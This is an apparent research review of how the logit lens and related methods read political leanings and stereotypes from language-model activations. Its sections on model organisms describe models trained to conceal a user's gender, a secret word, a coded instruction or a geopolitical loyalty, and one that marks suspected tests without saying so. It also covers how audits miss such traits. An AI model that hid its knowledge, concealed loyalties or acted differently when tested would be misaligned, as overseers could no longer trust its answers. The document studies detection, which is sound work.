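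The researchers then ranked the 16 values by each model's stated preferences and compared this ranking with the model's choices in moral dilemmas, where it always had to pick an action. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to choose between values when stating its preferences, and about 0.7 when it could also answer neutrally. When the models could stay neutral in the dilemmas too, many correlations fell to zero or below because so few definite choices remained to rank.

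A model's first token can match its written answer even when the model would not choose an option unless forced to. Lutz and colleagues compared two ways of recording a choice among fixed options, whereas Mahajan and colleagues counted how often a model makes a choice when it doesn't have to. This is a problem for research on latent leanings, because the questions of most interest are those on which a chat model declines to take a side, and forced answers to these questions are probably the least informative. However, Mahajan and colleagues studied general values, and party politics may work differently.

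### Uncertainty and sensitivity to wording

If a model's answers to a question are evenly split between *Yes* and *No*, it may be undecided however the researcher phrases the question, or it may be sure of its answer each time but change it with the phrasing. *Navigating the digital spectrum* separates these cases for eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. It takes the logits of the four answer keys at the final position, turns them into probabilities with a softmax over those four alone, and calculates the model's expected position on the Political Compass. It repeats this for 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other features of the prompt. If $C$ is the position on one axis and $s$ is the prompt, the total variance is

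$$\mathrm{Var}(C) = \mathbb{E}_s[\mathrm{Var}(C\mid s)] + \mathrm{Var}_s(\mathbb{E}[C\mid s])$$

The first term of the sum is the model's average uncertainty when the prompt stays the same, and the second is how much its average answer changes between prompts. If *Yes* counts as 1 and *No* as 0, a model that gives each answer a probability of 50 per cent under every wording has a variance of 0.25, all of it from uncertainty. A model that is certain of *Yes* under half the wordings and certain of *No* under the others has the same variance, but all of it comes from sensitivity to the prompt.

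The balance between the two depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software picks a token. In the four largest models, lowering the temperature reduced the uncertainty but made the answers more sensitive to the prompt, and the total stayed roughly the same. Always taking the most probable answer therefore makes a model look more stable than it is. A heatmap of top tokens has the same weakness, because a tiny change in the logits can switch a cell from *Yes* to *No*. Logit differences across many wordings would show that the model was nearly undecided.

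The larger models leaned to the libertarian left even after this averaging. The study also tested them with an instruction to answer as centrists, which changed the strength of Gemma 3 27B's answers more than their direction. On economic questions, the share of "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" answers fell from 61 to 21 per cent, but the share of left-leaning answers only fell from 71 to 64 per cent. So an instruction to be moderate can leave most of a model's political lean in place. The test has no neutral option, though, so the model might not lean left in a free reply.

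Comparing a chat model with its base model adds another difficulty, because chat training changes the format of the answers as well as their content. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) found in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* that *yes* and *no* are usually not among a base model's ten most probable tokens when the prompt simply asks a political question. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B did answer, but it switched from *no* to *yes* between two paraphrases of the claim that innocent people have nothing to fear from state security measures.

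To solve this, they show the model a Swiss member of parliament's answers to 60 questions and ask it to predict that politician's answer to one more. They average the predictions over many politicians and subtract the share who actually said yes. With these examples, nearly all the probability goes to *yes* and *no*, even in the base models. The results also depend less on wording. Across 50 paraphrases, the standard deviation for the chat model Llama 3.1 405B fell from 30.1 to 11.5 percentage points. For the 8B chat model, random answers in the examples worked about as well as real ones, so much of the improvement seems to come from showing the model what an answer looks like.

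This allows a direct comparison of base and chat models. On whether it is best for a child if one parent stays at home full-time, the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B overestimated the politicians' agreement by 17.7 and 21.0 points, while the chat versions underestimated it by 28.9 and 26.5 points. The same prompts would also make *yes* and *no* plausible next tokens, which a lens could track. But the lens would show the model's guess about a particular politician, and Haller and colleagues found that the last example in the prompt strongly influenced that guess.

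### Answers that form during written reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, hundreds of tokens may separate the answer position from the answer. *Navigating the digital spectrum* tested how much this matters by running the Qwen 3 models with and without reasoning. The models first wrote a free reply, and the study then added a phrase such as "Final answer key:" and recorded the probabilities of the four keys. With reasoning, the models scored an average of 0.33 points further left on an economic scale from −10 to 10, and their scores varied less between prompts. The two modes used different sampling settings, so reasoning may not fully explain these differences.

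Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the logit lens to follow the answer as it formed during reasoning, testing nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. They split the written reasoning into steps and applied the lens at the end of each one. If the correct answer's token had a probability above 30 per cent, they counted the model as committed to that answer. They then checked whether the text had already stated it.

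On average, the two matched at 61.9 per cent of steps. In the most common kind of mismatch, 58.0 per cent of those detected, the text continued while the probability of the answer barely changed. On one problem about which student had the highest average speed, the lens gave the right answer a probability of 97 per cent after the first step, and the model then did ten more steps of correct arithmetic before naming her.

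The 61.9 per cent is hard to interpret on its own, because a step also counts as a match when the lens shows no answer and the text hasn't stated one yet. If a model states its answer only in the last of ten steps, a lens that never detects anything would score 90 per cent. Li and colleagues also report that the answer never changed during the steps where the text merely continued, but this was close to guaranteed because they had selected those steps for their stable probabilities.

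Li and colleagues' tests on the text itself are more convincing. Replacing the text of such steps lowered the accuracy of the final answer by only 0.2 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Much of the reasoning after the apparent commitment therefore seems unnecessary for the answer. Li and colleagues do not conclude that written reasoning is useless in general, and they cite Boppana and colleagues, who found real changes of answer partway through the reasoning on some harder tasks.

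Li and colleagues also subtracted the answer's direction from the activations, at a strength of 1, 3, 5 or 10, to try to show that it influences the output. In one reasoning model, this changed whether the final answer was correct in up to 11 of 20 cases (55 per cent). But only a strength of 1 just removes the direction. A strength of 10 replaces it with nine times as much in the opposite direction, and some of the replies collapsed into repeated fragments of words. The paper reports whichever strength changed the answer's probability most, so 55 per cent probably overstates the effect.

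The lens readings were compared with two other methods. One of them, a tuned lens, gave the same result, committed or not, in at least 99.2 per cent of cases in each of four tests. This suggests that drift between layers did not distort the readings much, but both lenses decode with the same unembedding matrix, so they could share other errors.

Patchscopes uses the model's own layers to interpret an activation, whereas the logit lens skips the remaining layers. It copies the activation from one run into a second run, whose prompt gets the model to put that activation into words. For example, the second prompt might be "cat → cat, hello → hello, x →", with the copied activation replacing the one for *x*. If the activation represents *Paris*, the model should continue with "Paris".

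Patchscopes agreed with the logit lens on 75.6 per cent of steps at middle layers and 74.7 per cent at the final layers. In almost all the disagreements, Patchscopes detected the answer and the lens did not. Li and colleagues infer that the lens is conservative and that the true match between reasoning and commitment is at least as high as they measured. The first inference is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow, because if the lens misses a commitment made before the text states the answer, a real mismatch looks like a match.

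The lens can miss commitments at the end of a reasoning step because the answer does not come next. If the next word is *Therefore*, a model can have computed the answer without giving it any probability as the next token. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B derived 16 in one step, but the lens probability for that answer was zero. It reached 100 per cent only in the next step, where the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16."

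Researchers using this method on political questions would have to track *Yes* and *No* together, because there is no correct answer. Tracking the alternatives together would also be a useful precaution with factual questions. In one physics problem, the lens gave the correct option, B, a probability of at least 89 per cent through 15 steps, although the model's calculation led to a different result. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model knowing the answer while its reasoning goes wrong, but a general preference for the letter B could produce the same pattern. All seven of their problem sets have correct answers, so their results don't show whether a chat model settles on a political answer before it writes the arguments for both sides.

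## Tests on models trained to hide a known fact

Opinion questions have no correct answer to check a lens against, but researchers can test a lens on a fact they have trained a model to hide. They train the model to act on the fact and deny knowing it, then test whether a method recovers the fact from the activations. They call a model built for such a test a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology.

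In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to hide a known fact. The kind most relevant here acts on the user's gender but denies knowing it.

### A model that hides the user's gender

The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B, an open chat model from Google, on 500 answers to questions that users asked about themselves. In the female version, the answers always suit a woman. For example, when a user asks how much iron they need each day, the female version learned to say 18 mg and the male version 8 mg. The questions never mention the user's gender, so the model has to infer it from the pattern of the answers. Another 150 examples taught the model to decline when a user asks directly for their gender.

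Some of the training answers rely on stereotypes, which the models learned along with the secret. For example, the female version learned that the user spends a noticeable amount of time choosing an outfit for an important event, while the male version learned that a few minutes are enough.

To check that the models had learned the secret, Cywiński and colleagues asked 400 two-option questions whose answers depend on gender, such as which sex chromosomes the user has. The trained models did far better than the original Gemma, which scored close to chance.

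They then applied the logit lens at a middle layer to first-person pronouns in the user's message, such as "my", because they expected the model to represent the user's gender there. They gave the 200 most probable tokens, the question and the reply to an auditor, a smaller model called Gemma 3 4B. They told the auditor that the other model was hiding the user's gender and asked it to guess "male" or "female".

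Half of the test used everyday questions where gender rarely matters, such as how to improve posture at a desk. The auditor was right 51.8 per cent of the time when it saw only the question and the reply, and adding the lens tokens raised this to 68.2 per cent. The other half asked for the user's gender directly, and the tokens raised the rate from 50.5 to 66.2 per cent. If the auditor was right whenever the tokens contained a usable hint and guessed at random otherwise, an accuracy of 68 per cent would mean it had a hint in about 36 per cent of cases.

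As a control, the researchers gave the auditor lens tokens from the original Gemma on the everyday questions, and the auditor was right 51.5 per cent of the time. The improvement therefore came from the planted secret rather than, say, an association between desk work and men. The researchers don't report the same control for the direct questions, where the word "gender" in the prompt could by itself produce gendered lens tokens.

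The lists of tokens help explain why the auditor didn't do better. For one direct question to the male version, the top token was *own*, a natural next word after "my". *Manly* ranked 26th and *masculinity* 30th. *Female* ranked 36th, ahead of *male* at 41st, so a researcher who tracked only those two words would have got the wrong answer. Cywiński and colleagues suspect that the model represents the two genders in closely related ways, though they found that the highest-ranked gendered words usually matched the correct gender.

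They also compared each activation directly with the tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. For the male version, this often ranked words for women above words for men. Comparing raw scores requires a baseline here, as it does with party names.

Sparse autoencoders did better than the logit lens. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks an activation down into features, many of which have a short description, such as "references to gold". Given descriptions of the active features, the auditor identified the gender 85.4 per cent of the time on everyday questions and 87.0 per cent on direct ones. But the descriptions were first filtered to keep only those related to gender, while the lens tokens were not, so the comparison probably makes the lens look worse than it is.

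Techniques that get round the refusal using only text reached 95 to 98 per cent, so the lens was not the best way to uncover this secret.

Each version attributes the same gender to every user, which also limits what the test shows for demographic research. The lens recovered this constant assumption, but the results don't show whether it would detect a guess that a model makes about a particular user based on clues in her messages.

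### A secret word and a coded instruction

The second kind of model gives hints about a secret word, such as *gold*, but never says it. Here the researchers applied the lens at the template tokens that open the assistant's turn and passed the top 100 tokens to the auditor. The third kind, based on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, follows an instruction hidden in the prompt in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The auditor made five guesses at the instruction, and its score depended on how close the best guess came in meaning.

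The table gives the auditor's success rate, in per cent, for all three secrets. "Ordinary" questions are everyday requests or requests for a hint, and "direct" questions ask for the secret.

| Information for the auditor | Gender, ordinary | Gender, direct | Word, ordinary | Word, direct | Instruction, ordinary | Instruction, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and reply only | 52 | 50 | 42 | 1 | 24 | 13 |
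| Plus logit-lens tokens | 68 | 66 | 84 | 4 | 19 | 21 |
| Plus tokens with similar embeddings | 56 | 58 | 85 | 3 | 49 | 52 |
| Plus feature descriptions | 85 | 87 | 62 | 1 | 20 | 26 |

The lens did best on the secret word when the model was giving hints. In one example, a user asked for a clue, and at the same layer the lens ranked the secret word, *gold*, first and *Sorry*, the usual start of a refusal, second. Someone looking for hidden opinions might similarly expect *Yes* and *There* to both be prominent at one layer.

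When users demanded the word outright, the lens was almost useless. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a request without using the word, so the word is often absent from the activations. Similarly, a chat model may decline to take a side on abortion as soon as it recognises the topic, without working out an answer. If the lens then shows neither *Yes* nor *No*, this is little evidence of which side the model would take in a reply where it had to choose. Researchers could usefully apply the lens to such replies too, for instance debate summaries or policy recommendations.

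With the coded instruction, the lens tokens lowered the score on ordinary questions from 24 to 19 per cent. This is an exception to the paper's summary claim that the lens consistently helped. One likely reason is that the lens predicts the next token, which in the middle of a code is usually more code. Comparing activations with embeddings, which can show the word the model has just decoded, did much better.

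### Traces in unrelated text

In an earlier draft of the same paper, the activation-based methods looked much stronger on the secret word. The researchers had trained those models on almost nothing but the secret, which biased the activations towards it in general. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied this bias directly. They ran a model before and after narrow training on 10,000 samples of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the training. At a middle layer, they subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's, for each of the first five tokens, and averaged over the $N$ samples:

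$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{trained}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x_n)\right)$$

Here $x_n$ is a sample and $j$ is the token's position. The subtraction removes what both models represent in the same way about each text and leaves what the training added across all texts. The researchers decoded this difference with the logit lens and with Patchscopes, which uses the model's own layers, and found Patchscopes more informative. They also added the difference to the trained model's activations while it generated text. Because of the normalisation, the decoded tokens don't show how large the difference is.

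The tests covered 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, others had learned to give bad medical or financial advice, and six hid a secret word. One had learned to prefer cats from training data that consisted only of numbers, and its activation difference still decoded to *cat*, *kitty* and *tiger*. Depending on the kind of model, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 Patchscopes tokens related to the training subject.

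An agent based on GPT-5 then had to describe what each model had learned, and another model graded the description from 1 to 5. With the decoded differences and five questions to the models, the agent scored at least 2 for 91 per cent of them. Without the differences, it did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. But a 2 usually required identifying only the broad subject. The agent scored 4 or better, which required specific details, for 30 per cent of the models with the differences and 1 per cent without them. For example, one planted falsehood concerned abortion in Kansas, and a list of words about abortion would identify that subject without revealing the false claim the model had learned.

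Minder and colleagues think the bias is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they found the direction in which the trained model's activations differed from the original model's, and replaced the trained model's component along that direction with the original's. This made predictions worse on the training texts in all three models tested, and better on ordinary text in two of them.

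Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace. Adding a tenth as much unrelated text as original data reduced it considerably, and with equal amounts the agents no longer averaged above a 2. Training a base model into a general chat model left little or no trace. Petrowitsch and colleagues also found that such a trace largely disappears if the training penalises any change in the model's behaviour on ordinary text. So finding nothing political when comparing a chat model with its base model on unrelated text is not evidence that chat training left the model neutral.

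### From planted secrets to ordinary training

*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a test model's activations should not contain obvious, unrealistic signals on general prompts. A method that works only because of such signals may fail on a model that learned the same trait in ordinary training.

To test how much the training method matters, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small models to have one of three habits: repeating false facts about baking, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the topic was military. They taught each habit in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the versions showed it about equally often. In the most realistic method, they rewrote part of the data from the model's original training on preferred and rejected replies, so that it learned the habit along with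 everything else at that stage. They also made "students", new models that learned a habit only by imitating the replies of a model that already had it.

One of the four methods compared used activation oracles, models trained to describe activations in words. These revealed the habit in 41.1 per cent of cases on average for the directly trained models, but in only 10.8 per cent for the most realistic versions and 16.3 per cent for the students. Since all the versions behaved similarly, the difference must come mostly from how the models learned the habit.

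The researchers applied the logit lens to activation differences and added up the probabilities of words related to the habit. Many of these scores were no higher than those for words related to one of the other habits. Where they were higher, the realistic version was often among the hardest to detect, except for Italian food, the only preference among the three habits. Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make a habit harder to find, unlike in Minder and colleagues' experiments. All of the models had only about a billion parameters, so larger ones could give different results.

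In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including political ones such as a secret geopolitical loyalty and opposition to AI regulation. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit it, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. Access to the logit lens gave it little benefit on any type of model, while the best text-based tool raised its success rate to 58.0 per cent.

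This result may understate what the lens can show. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often didn't use a tool enough, couldn't tell useful results from noise, or failed to turn evidence into a guess. They also ran the lens on 50 general prompts, which may not bring out a loyalty that affects only replies about certain countries. Still, a researcher looking for unknown leanings would face the same difficulties. The agent also found behaviours more easily in models that had learned them from documents describing the behaviour than in models trained on example conversations.

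Training can also change what a model represents instead of teaching it to hide something. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used the Jacobian lens to count words such as *false* and *wrong* while a model processed text that treated a falsehood as true. These words appeared often in the original Qwen3-8B, but in versions that had learned the falsehood from documents, they were about as rare as for true statements. If chat training affects political opinions similarly, it may leave no suppressed opinion for a lens to detect.

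In most of these tests, the secret stays the same across prompts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a test where the hidden state varies. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the sign § to its answer whenever it recognised that it was being tested, and not to mention this in its reasoning. They used the sign to label each prompt, then tried to predict the label from earlier activations with ten linear probes, 22 scores from the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles. None of these did so reliably.

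The sign may not be a perfect label. With no system message, the model added it to 91 per cent of its answers on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but never on a set of harmful requests where the original model had sometimes remarked that it might be in a test. The failure is still relevant to political research, because a user's politics also vary from one conversation to the next. A model's general tilt to the left would be more like the word *gold*, which was the same in every conversation. The successes with planted secrets are therefore better evidence that a lens could find such a tilt than that it could show what a model has inferred about a particular user.

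## Lens readings of stereotypes and political opinions

Researchers who plant a secret in a model know what the lens should show. The stereotypes a model learns in ordinary training are closer to the hidden leanings people worry about, and they are also fairly easy to test, because researchers can use existing sentences that pair a stereotypical word with an alternative.

### Sentences with a stereotype and an alternative

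StereoSet is a collection of English sentences, each with a gap and three options for filling it. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are *soft* (the stereotype), *determined* (the anti-stereotype) and *fish*, a meaningless option that helps to check whether a model understands the sentence. Some items offer three follow-up sentences instead. Annotators wrote the sentences and options around target terms such as "Arab" or "doctor". According to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), StereoSet has 16,995 items and 321 target terms, of which 149 concern race, 120 professions, 40 gender and 12 religion.

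*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) describes CrowS-Pairs as pairs of very similar sentences, one with a stereotype about a marginalised group and one without. The pairs cover nine kinds of bias, including race, age, disability and nationality. A researcher can compare the two sentences by adding up the log-probabilities of each one's tokens and seeing which total is higher. The lens allows the same calculation at an earlier layer, but it then has to be reliable at every position in the sentence. StereoSet is easier to use with a chat model because it has gaps, unlike CrowS-Pairs, and each gap needs only one position.

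An early study of this kind, Prakash and Lee's *Layered Bias* (2023), applied the logit lens to OPT, LLaMA and LLaMA 2 on both collections, before and after training meant to reduce bias. All three models are now mainly of historical interest.

### A request to avoid stereotypes

In a 2025 workshop paper, *Prompt-based Bias Control in Large Language Models*, Cassese, Puccetti and Esuli asked whether telling a chat model to avoid stereotypes changes its intermediate layers or only its output. They describe their study as the first to use the logit lens for this task. It may be the first to use the lens to study the effect of such an instruction, but *Layered Bias* had already used the lens on StereoSet.

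The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. In the plain prompt, they asked for the single most adequate word to fill the gap. In the fair prompt, they added that the word had to be inoffensive and free from stereotypes. At each layer, they compared the first tokens of the three StereoSet words at the answer position. The table gives the results for sentences about race, in per cent. The remainder in each case is the share for the unrelated word.

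| Model and layer | Stereotype, plain prompt | Anti-stereotype, plain prompt | Stereotype, fair prompt | Anti-stereotype, fair prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, middle | 33 | 33 | 32 | 36 |
| Llama, second-to-last | 59 | 29 | 52 | 36 |
| Llama, last | 63 | 26 | 53 | 37 |
| OLMo, middle | 35 | 36 | 33 | 38 |
| OLMo, second-to-last | 59 | 28 | 52 | 35 |
| OLMo, last | 60 | 28 | 54 | 36 |
| Gemma, middle | 31 | 35 | 30 | 36 |
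| Gemma, second-to-last | 83 | 9 | 82 | 10 |
| Gemma, last | 63 | 33 | 51 | 42 |

Cassese and colleagues describe these figures as average relative probabilities. But before rounding, each matches a whole number of sentences out of 960. Llama's 63.23 per cent for the stereotype, for example, is 607 of 960. So each figure is probably the share of sentences in which that word scored highest of the three, perhaps by a tiny margin in many of them.

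The paper concludes that the stereotype stays ahead of the anti-stereotype at most layers with either prompt, but its figures support this only for about the second half of each model. Up to layers 15 to 17 of 32 in Llama and OLMo, and layers 20 to 22 of 42 in Gemma, each of the three words gets about a third. A word like *fish* does as well as *soft* at those layers, so the lens can't yet decode anything about the answer, though the layers may still encode stereotypes. In Llama, the stereotype pulls ahead at about the depth where the answers to multiple-choice questions also begin to appear.

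In the last layer, the fair prompt lowered the stereotype's share by about 11 points in Llama and Gemma and 6 in OLMo, and most of this went to the anti-stereotype. The stereotype still stayed ahead of the anti-stereotype in all three models.

To test how the request affects actual replies, the researchers had the models write eight words for each of 100 sentences about race. Human judges found stereotypes in 36 per cent of Gemma's lists with the plain prompt and 14 per cent with the fair one. Llama went from 33 to 24 per cent, which could be chance with so few sentences, and OLMo stayed at 31. But Gemma's lens results, averaged over all layers, changed the least of the three. The change in the last layer matched the replies better, as it was largest in Gemma and smallest in OLMo. The last layer is just the model's ordinary output, though, so on this evidence the intermediate layers added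 nothing to the prediction. The evidence is weak either way, because it comes from only three models and two rather different tasks.

Gemma's last layer seems to show late suppression. With the plain prompt, the stereotype led in 83 per cent of sentences one layer before the end and in 63 per cent at the end, while the anti-stereotype rose from 9 to 33 per cent. The fairness request can't be the cause, because the plain prompt doesn't contain it. Chat training might have made the last layer suppress stereotypes, or drift between layers may make lens readings of the second-to-last layer inaccurate. A tuned lens would help decide between these explanations, but Cassese and colleagues left it out because of the computation it requires. Running the base version of Gemma 2 on the same sentences would show whether the drop is related to chat training.

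The results also call for caution because the three StereoSet words were consistently absent from the models' most probable words, so the study compares answers that the models would seldom give. The prompt also began with example answers that included a stereotype, an anti-stereotype and an unrelated word (*dangerous*, *important* and *frame* for "Afghanistan is a ___ country"), so it presented a nonsensical answer as acceptable.

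More importantly, a stereotypical word can rank above the alternative because it is common or fits the grammar. Swapping the groups would test this. If *soft* also ranks above *determined* in "Boys tend to be more ___ than girls", its higher rank has little to do with girls.

The lens could show a stereotype that is missing from the reply if a system adjusts token scores after the last layer. *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation* (2025) proposes lowering the scores of stereotype-related tokens at this point, and reports that this reduces bias on StereoSet by 70 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 62 per cent in a Llama model. Because the penalty applies after all the layers have run, the lens would presumably still show the stereotype in the layers that favoured it, and "suppression" would be the right word in this case.

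### *He* or *she* after "The doctor said that"

Pronouns are easier to track than StereoSet's words, because *he* and *she* are single tokens and likely continuations of many sentences. Prakash and Lee (2024), in *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models*, recorded which of the two had the higher logit after openings such as "The doctor said that". They used the base models Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, so their results concern associations learned from text, not the behaviour of a chat assistant. By layer 20 in Llama 3 and layer 22 in the other two, the stereotypical pronoun had the higher logit in more than 70 per cent of the samples.

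That number is less impressive than it sounds. The paper doesn't state how many samples there were, but it lists 55 professions and 15 sentence openings, which would make 825 sentences if the researchers combined them all. Forty of the professions are stereotypically male, from surgeon to wrestler, and only 15 are stereotypically female. A model that scored *he* above *she* after every profession would therefore follow the stereotype in 73 per cent of the sentences. The result at layer 20 may reflect nothing more than a general preference for *he*. By the final output the stereotype does depend on the profession, since the models followed it in 99 to 100 per cent of samples. (The paper's text defines this score the other way round, but its other results only make sense in this direction.)

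Prakash and Lee call their lens analysis preliminary and rely mainly on interventions. They replaced the output of the multilayer perceptrons at the position of the profession with their output for a profession of the opposite stereotype, using "nanny" for male professions and "wrestler" for female ones. Doing this in layers 1 to 5 was enough to reverse the order of the pronouns in 75 per cent of samples for Llama 3 and 73 per cent for Mistral. It worked less often in Llama 2.

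The information that leads to *he* is present at the word "doctor" within the first few layers, about 15 layers before the lens shows a stereotypical order at the end of the sentence. Chen and colleagues found a similar delay for users' opinions, which affected the answer while the lens did not yet show them. The delay is longer for stereotypes, partly because the information starts at a different position and attention has to carry it to the end. Applying the lens only at the last position would therefore place the origin of the bias far too late.

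But replacing the activations for "doctor" with those for "nanny" may change more than gender, because the model may continue as if the sentence were about a nanny. The researchers checked this by generating text for 20 reversed samples per model. The pronoun switched in 80 to 100 per cent of samples across the models, but the text clearly fitted the original profession in only 40 per cent of cases for Llama 3, 55 per cent for Mistral and 75 per cent for Llama 2. The experiment shows where the model gets the pronoun from, but it doesn't fully separate gender from profession.

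They also replaced the output of the perceptrons from layer 21 onwards, this time at the end of the sentence. The order of the pronouns stayed the same in 93 per cent of samples for Llama 3, 97 per cent for Mistral and 100 per cent for Llama 2. These late perceptrons mostly widen an existing gap between the pronouns.

Even when a chat model ranks *he* clearly above other pronouns, the stereotype may not be the reason. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses short texts in which three possible reasons lead to three different pronouns. In one, a technician "thought that they had been having a bad day", the next sentence calls a customer *she*, and the model then has to continue "The technician said that". The model should produce *they* if it uses the technician's stated pronoun, *she* if it repeats the latest pronoun, and *he* if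 it relies on the stereotype.

The researchers then searched for a part of the activations that they could transplant from one text into another to change the pronoun as each explanation predicts. They found one for every explanation in all six models they searched. In Llama 3.1 8B, the transplant worked best at layer 8 of 32, and for the stereotype it produced the predicted pronoun in 74 per cent of cases. No single explanation accounted for the models' choices, but a combination of the three predicted 91 to 99.5 per cent of them. The parts for the stereotype and the stated pronoun overlapped a good deal, so even this method could not fully separate them. A lens would show a score for *he* but not which of the three explanations accounts for it.

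### The missing study of party preference

No published study seems to have used the plain logit lens to find out which party a chat model prefers. The closest study is about predicting elections. In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models descriptions of voters, including their age, education, income and views on immigration, to test whether the models' activations predict how such people vote better than the models' answers do.

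Their method relies on the fact that a multilayer perceptron adds up many fixed vectors $v_i$, each with a weight $m_i$ that depends on the input:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

Ignoring normalisation, each vector $v_i$ directly adds $m_i\,(r_t \cdot v_i)$ to the logit of token $t$, where $r_t$ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. This is direct logit attribution on a smaller scale. To find the vectors connected with a party, Ball and colleagues trained a probe on party positions from voting-advice websites and selected vectors that pointed in a similar direction to the probe. They kept only the vectors that made the party's name less probable when reversed, then measured how strongly each voter description activated them.

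In many cases, the resulting estimates were closer than the models' output probabilities to real surveys from six countries. The gains were most consistent for demographic attributes such as age and education in the United States and Britain. They were also larger in chat models than in the base versions for most countries. Chat training apparently distorts a model's outputs about voters more than its internal representations of them.

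This is good evidence that political information can be present in the activations even when the output reflects it poorly. But a model that connects young graduates with a left-wing party may just have learned how young graduates vote. Ball and colleagues say that their findings don't imply that models hold preferences or beliefs. A study of a model's own leaning would have to ask for the model's judgement without describing a voter, and chat models tend to decline such requests.

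### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a researcher asks a chat model with 32 layers which of the two main American parties has the better tax policy, and starts the reply with "The better policy comes from the". At layer 20, the lens gives *Democratic* a probability of 0.0037 and *Republican* 0.0005.

At this layer, *Democratic* and *Republican* together have only 0.42 per cent of the total probability, so neither is a likely next word. Of that 0.42 per cent, *Democratic* has 88 per cent and *Republican* 12.

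The natural logarithm of the ratio, called the log-odds, is easier to correct than a percentage:

$$\ln\frac{0.0037}{0.0005} \approx 2.0$$

The logit difference between two party names needs a baseline from prompts without political content. If the difference is 2.0 after a political question and 1.7 on the baseline prompts, the split between the names is already 85 to 15 without the question. The question adds only 0.3, which multiplies the odds by about 1.35.

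Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, do the same subtraction for gender, using final output probabilities instead of a lens. They compare the log-odds of *she* and *he* after "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" with the log-odds after "Someone was walking down the street". Across 124 stereotypically male or female concepts, such as shops, sports and jobs, mentioning a concept unconnected to the person moved the log-odds towards the stereotyped gender by 0.66 on average. The shift was 0.81 when the person was connected to the concept, for instance by shopping at the store. They could use only base models, because chat models gave the pronouns negligible probability at that position.

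The same effect could mislead political research. If mentioning a walk past a shop nearly doubles the odds of one pronoun, then mentioning unions or churches in a tax question could change the odds of a party's name without reflecting any judgement about the party's policy. The 0.3 in the example may therefore come from the topic.

Asking the reverse question can separate the two. If the model favours the Democrats' tax policy, then asking which party has the *worse* policy should lower the log-odds of *Democratic*, while an association with the topic should stay the same. Suppose the reverse question gives 1.8. Half the difference between the two questions is then the preference:

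$$\frac{2.0 - 1.8}{2} = 0.1$$

Of the original 2.0, 1.7 was present without any political content, 0.2 came from the topic of tax, and the remaining 0.1 is a possible preference. This breakdown is valid only if the model has already processed the word "worse" by layer 20. The researcher could check that with pairs of factual questions, such as which of two countries is larger and which is smaller.

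### Controls for a real study

Many chat prompts name both options, and models often favour one position in the list. If the log-odds, after subtracting the neutral prompts, are 0.9 with *Democratic* first and −0.3 with *Republican* first, their average is 0.3. The order shifts the result from that average by 0.6 in either direction, twice as much as the question does. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) measured how much political choices depend on which option is called A and which B. Gemma 4 12B, Ministral 3 14B and Qwen3 32B were sensitive to the swap in all five policy areas compared, including health, education and the economy. Every question should therefore appear in both orders.

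Each question should also appear in several paraphrases, for the same reasons as in tests of written answers, but the number of different questions matters more. If the results for 40 questions have a standard deviation of 1.2, their average has a standard error of about 0.19, so an average of 0.3 could easily be chance. Forty paraphrases of a single question might agree much more closely but would measure the model's leaning only on that question.

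Subtracting a neutral baseline may not remove the whole effect of word frequency. In a political text, a common party name might gain more than a rare one because it appears more often in such texts. Researchers can check for this with a pair of non-political words that differ in frequency by about as much as the party names do. If the tax questions also raise the more common of those two words by 0.3, word frequency alone can explain the party result. When researchers are free to choose the words, as with *progressive* and *conservative*, it is better to pick words of similar frequency from the start.

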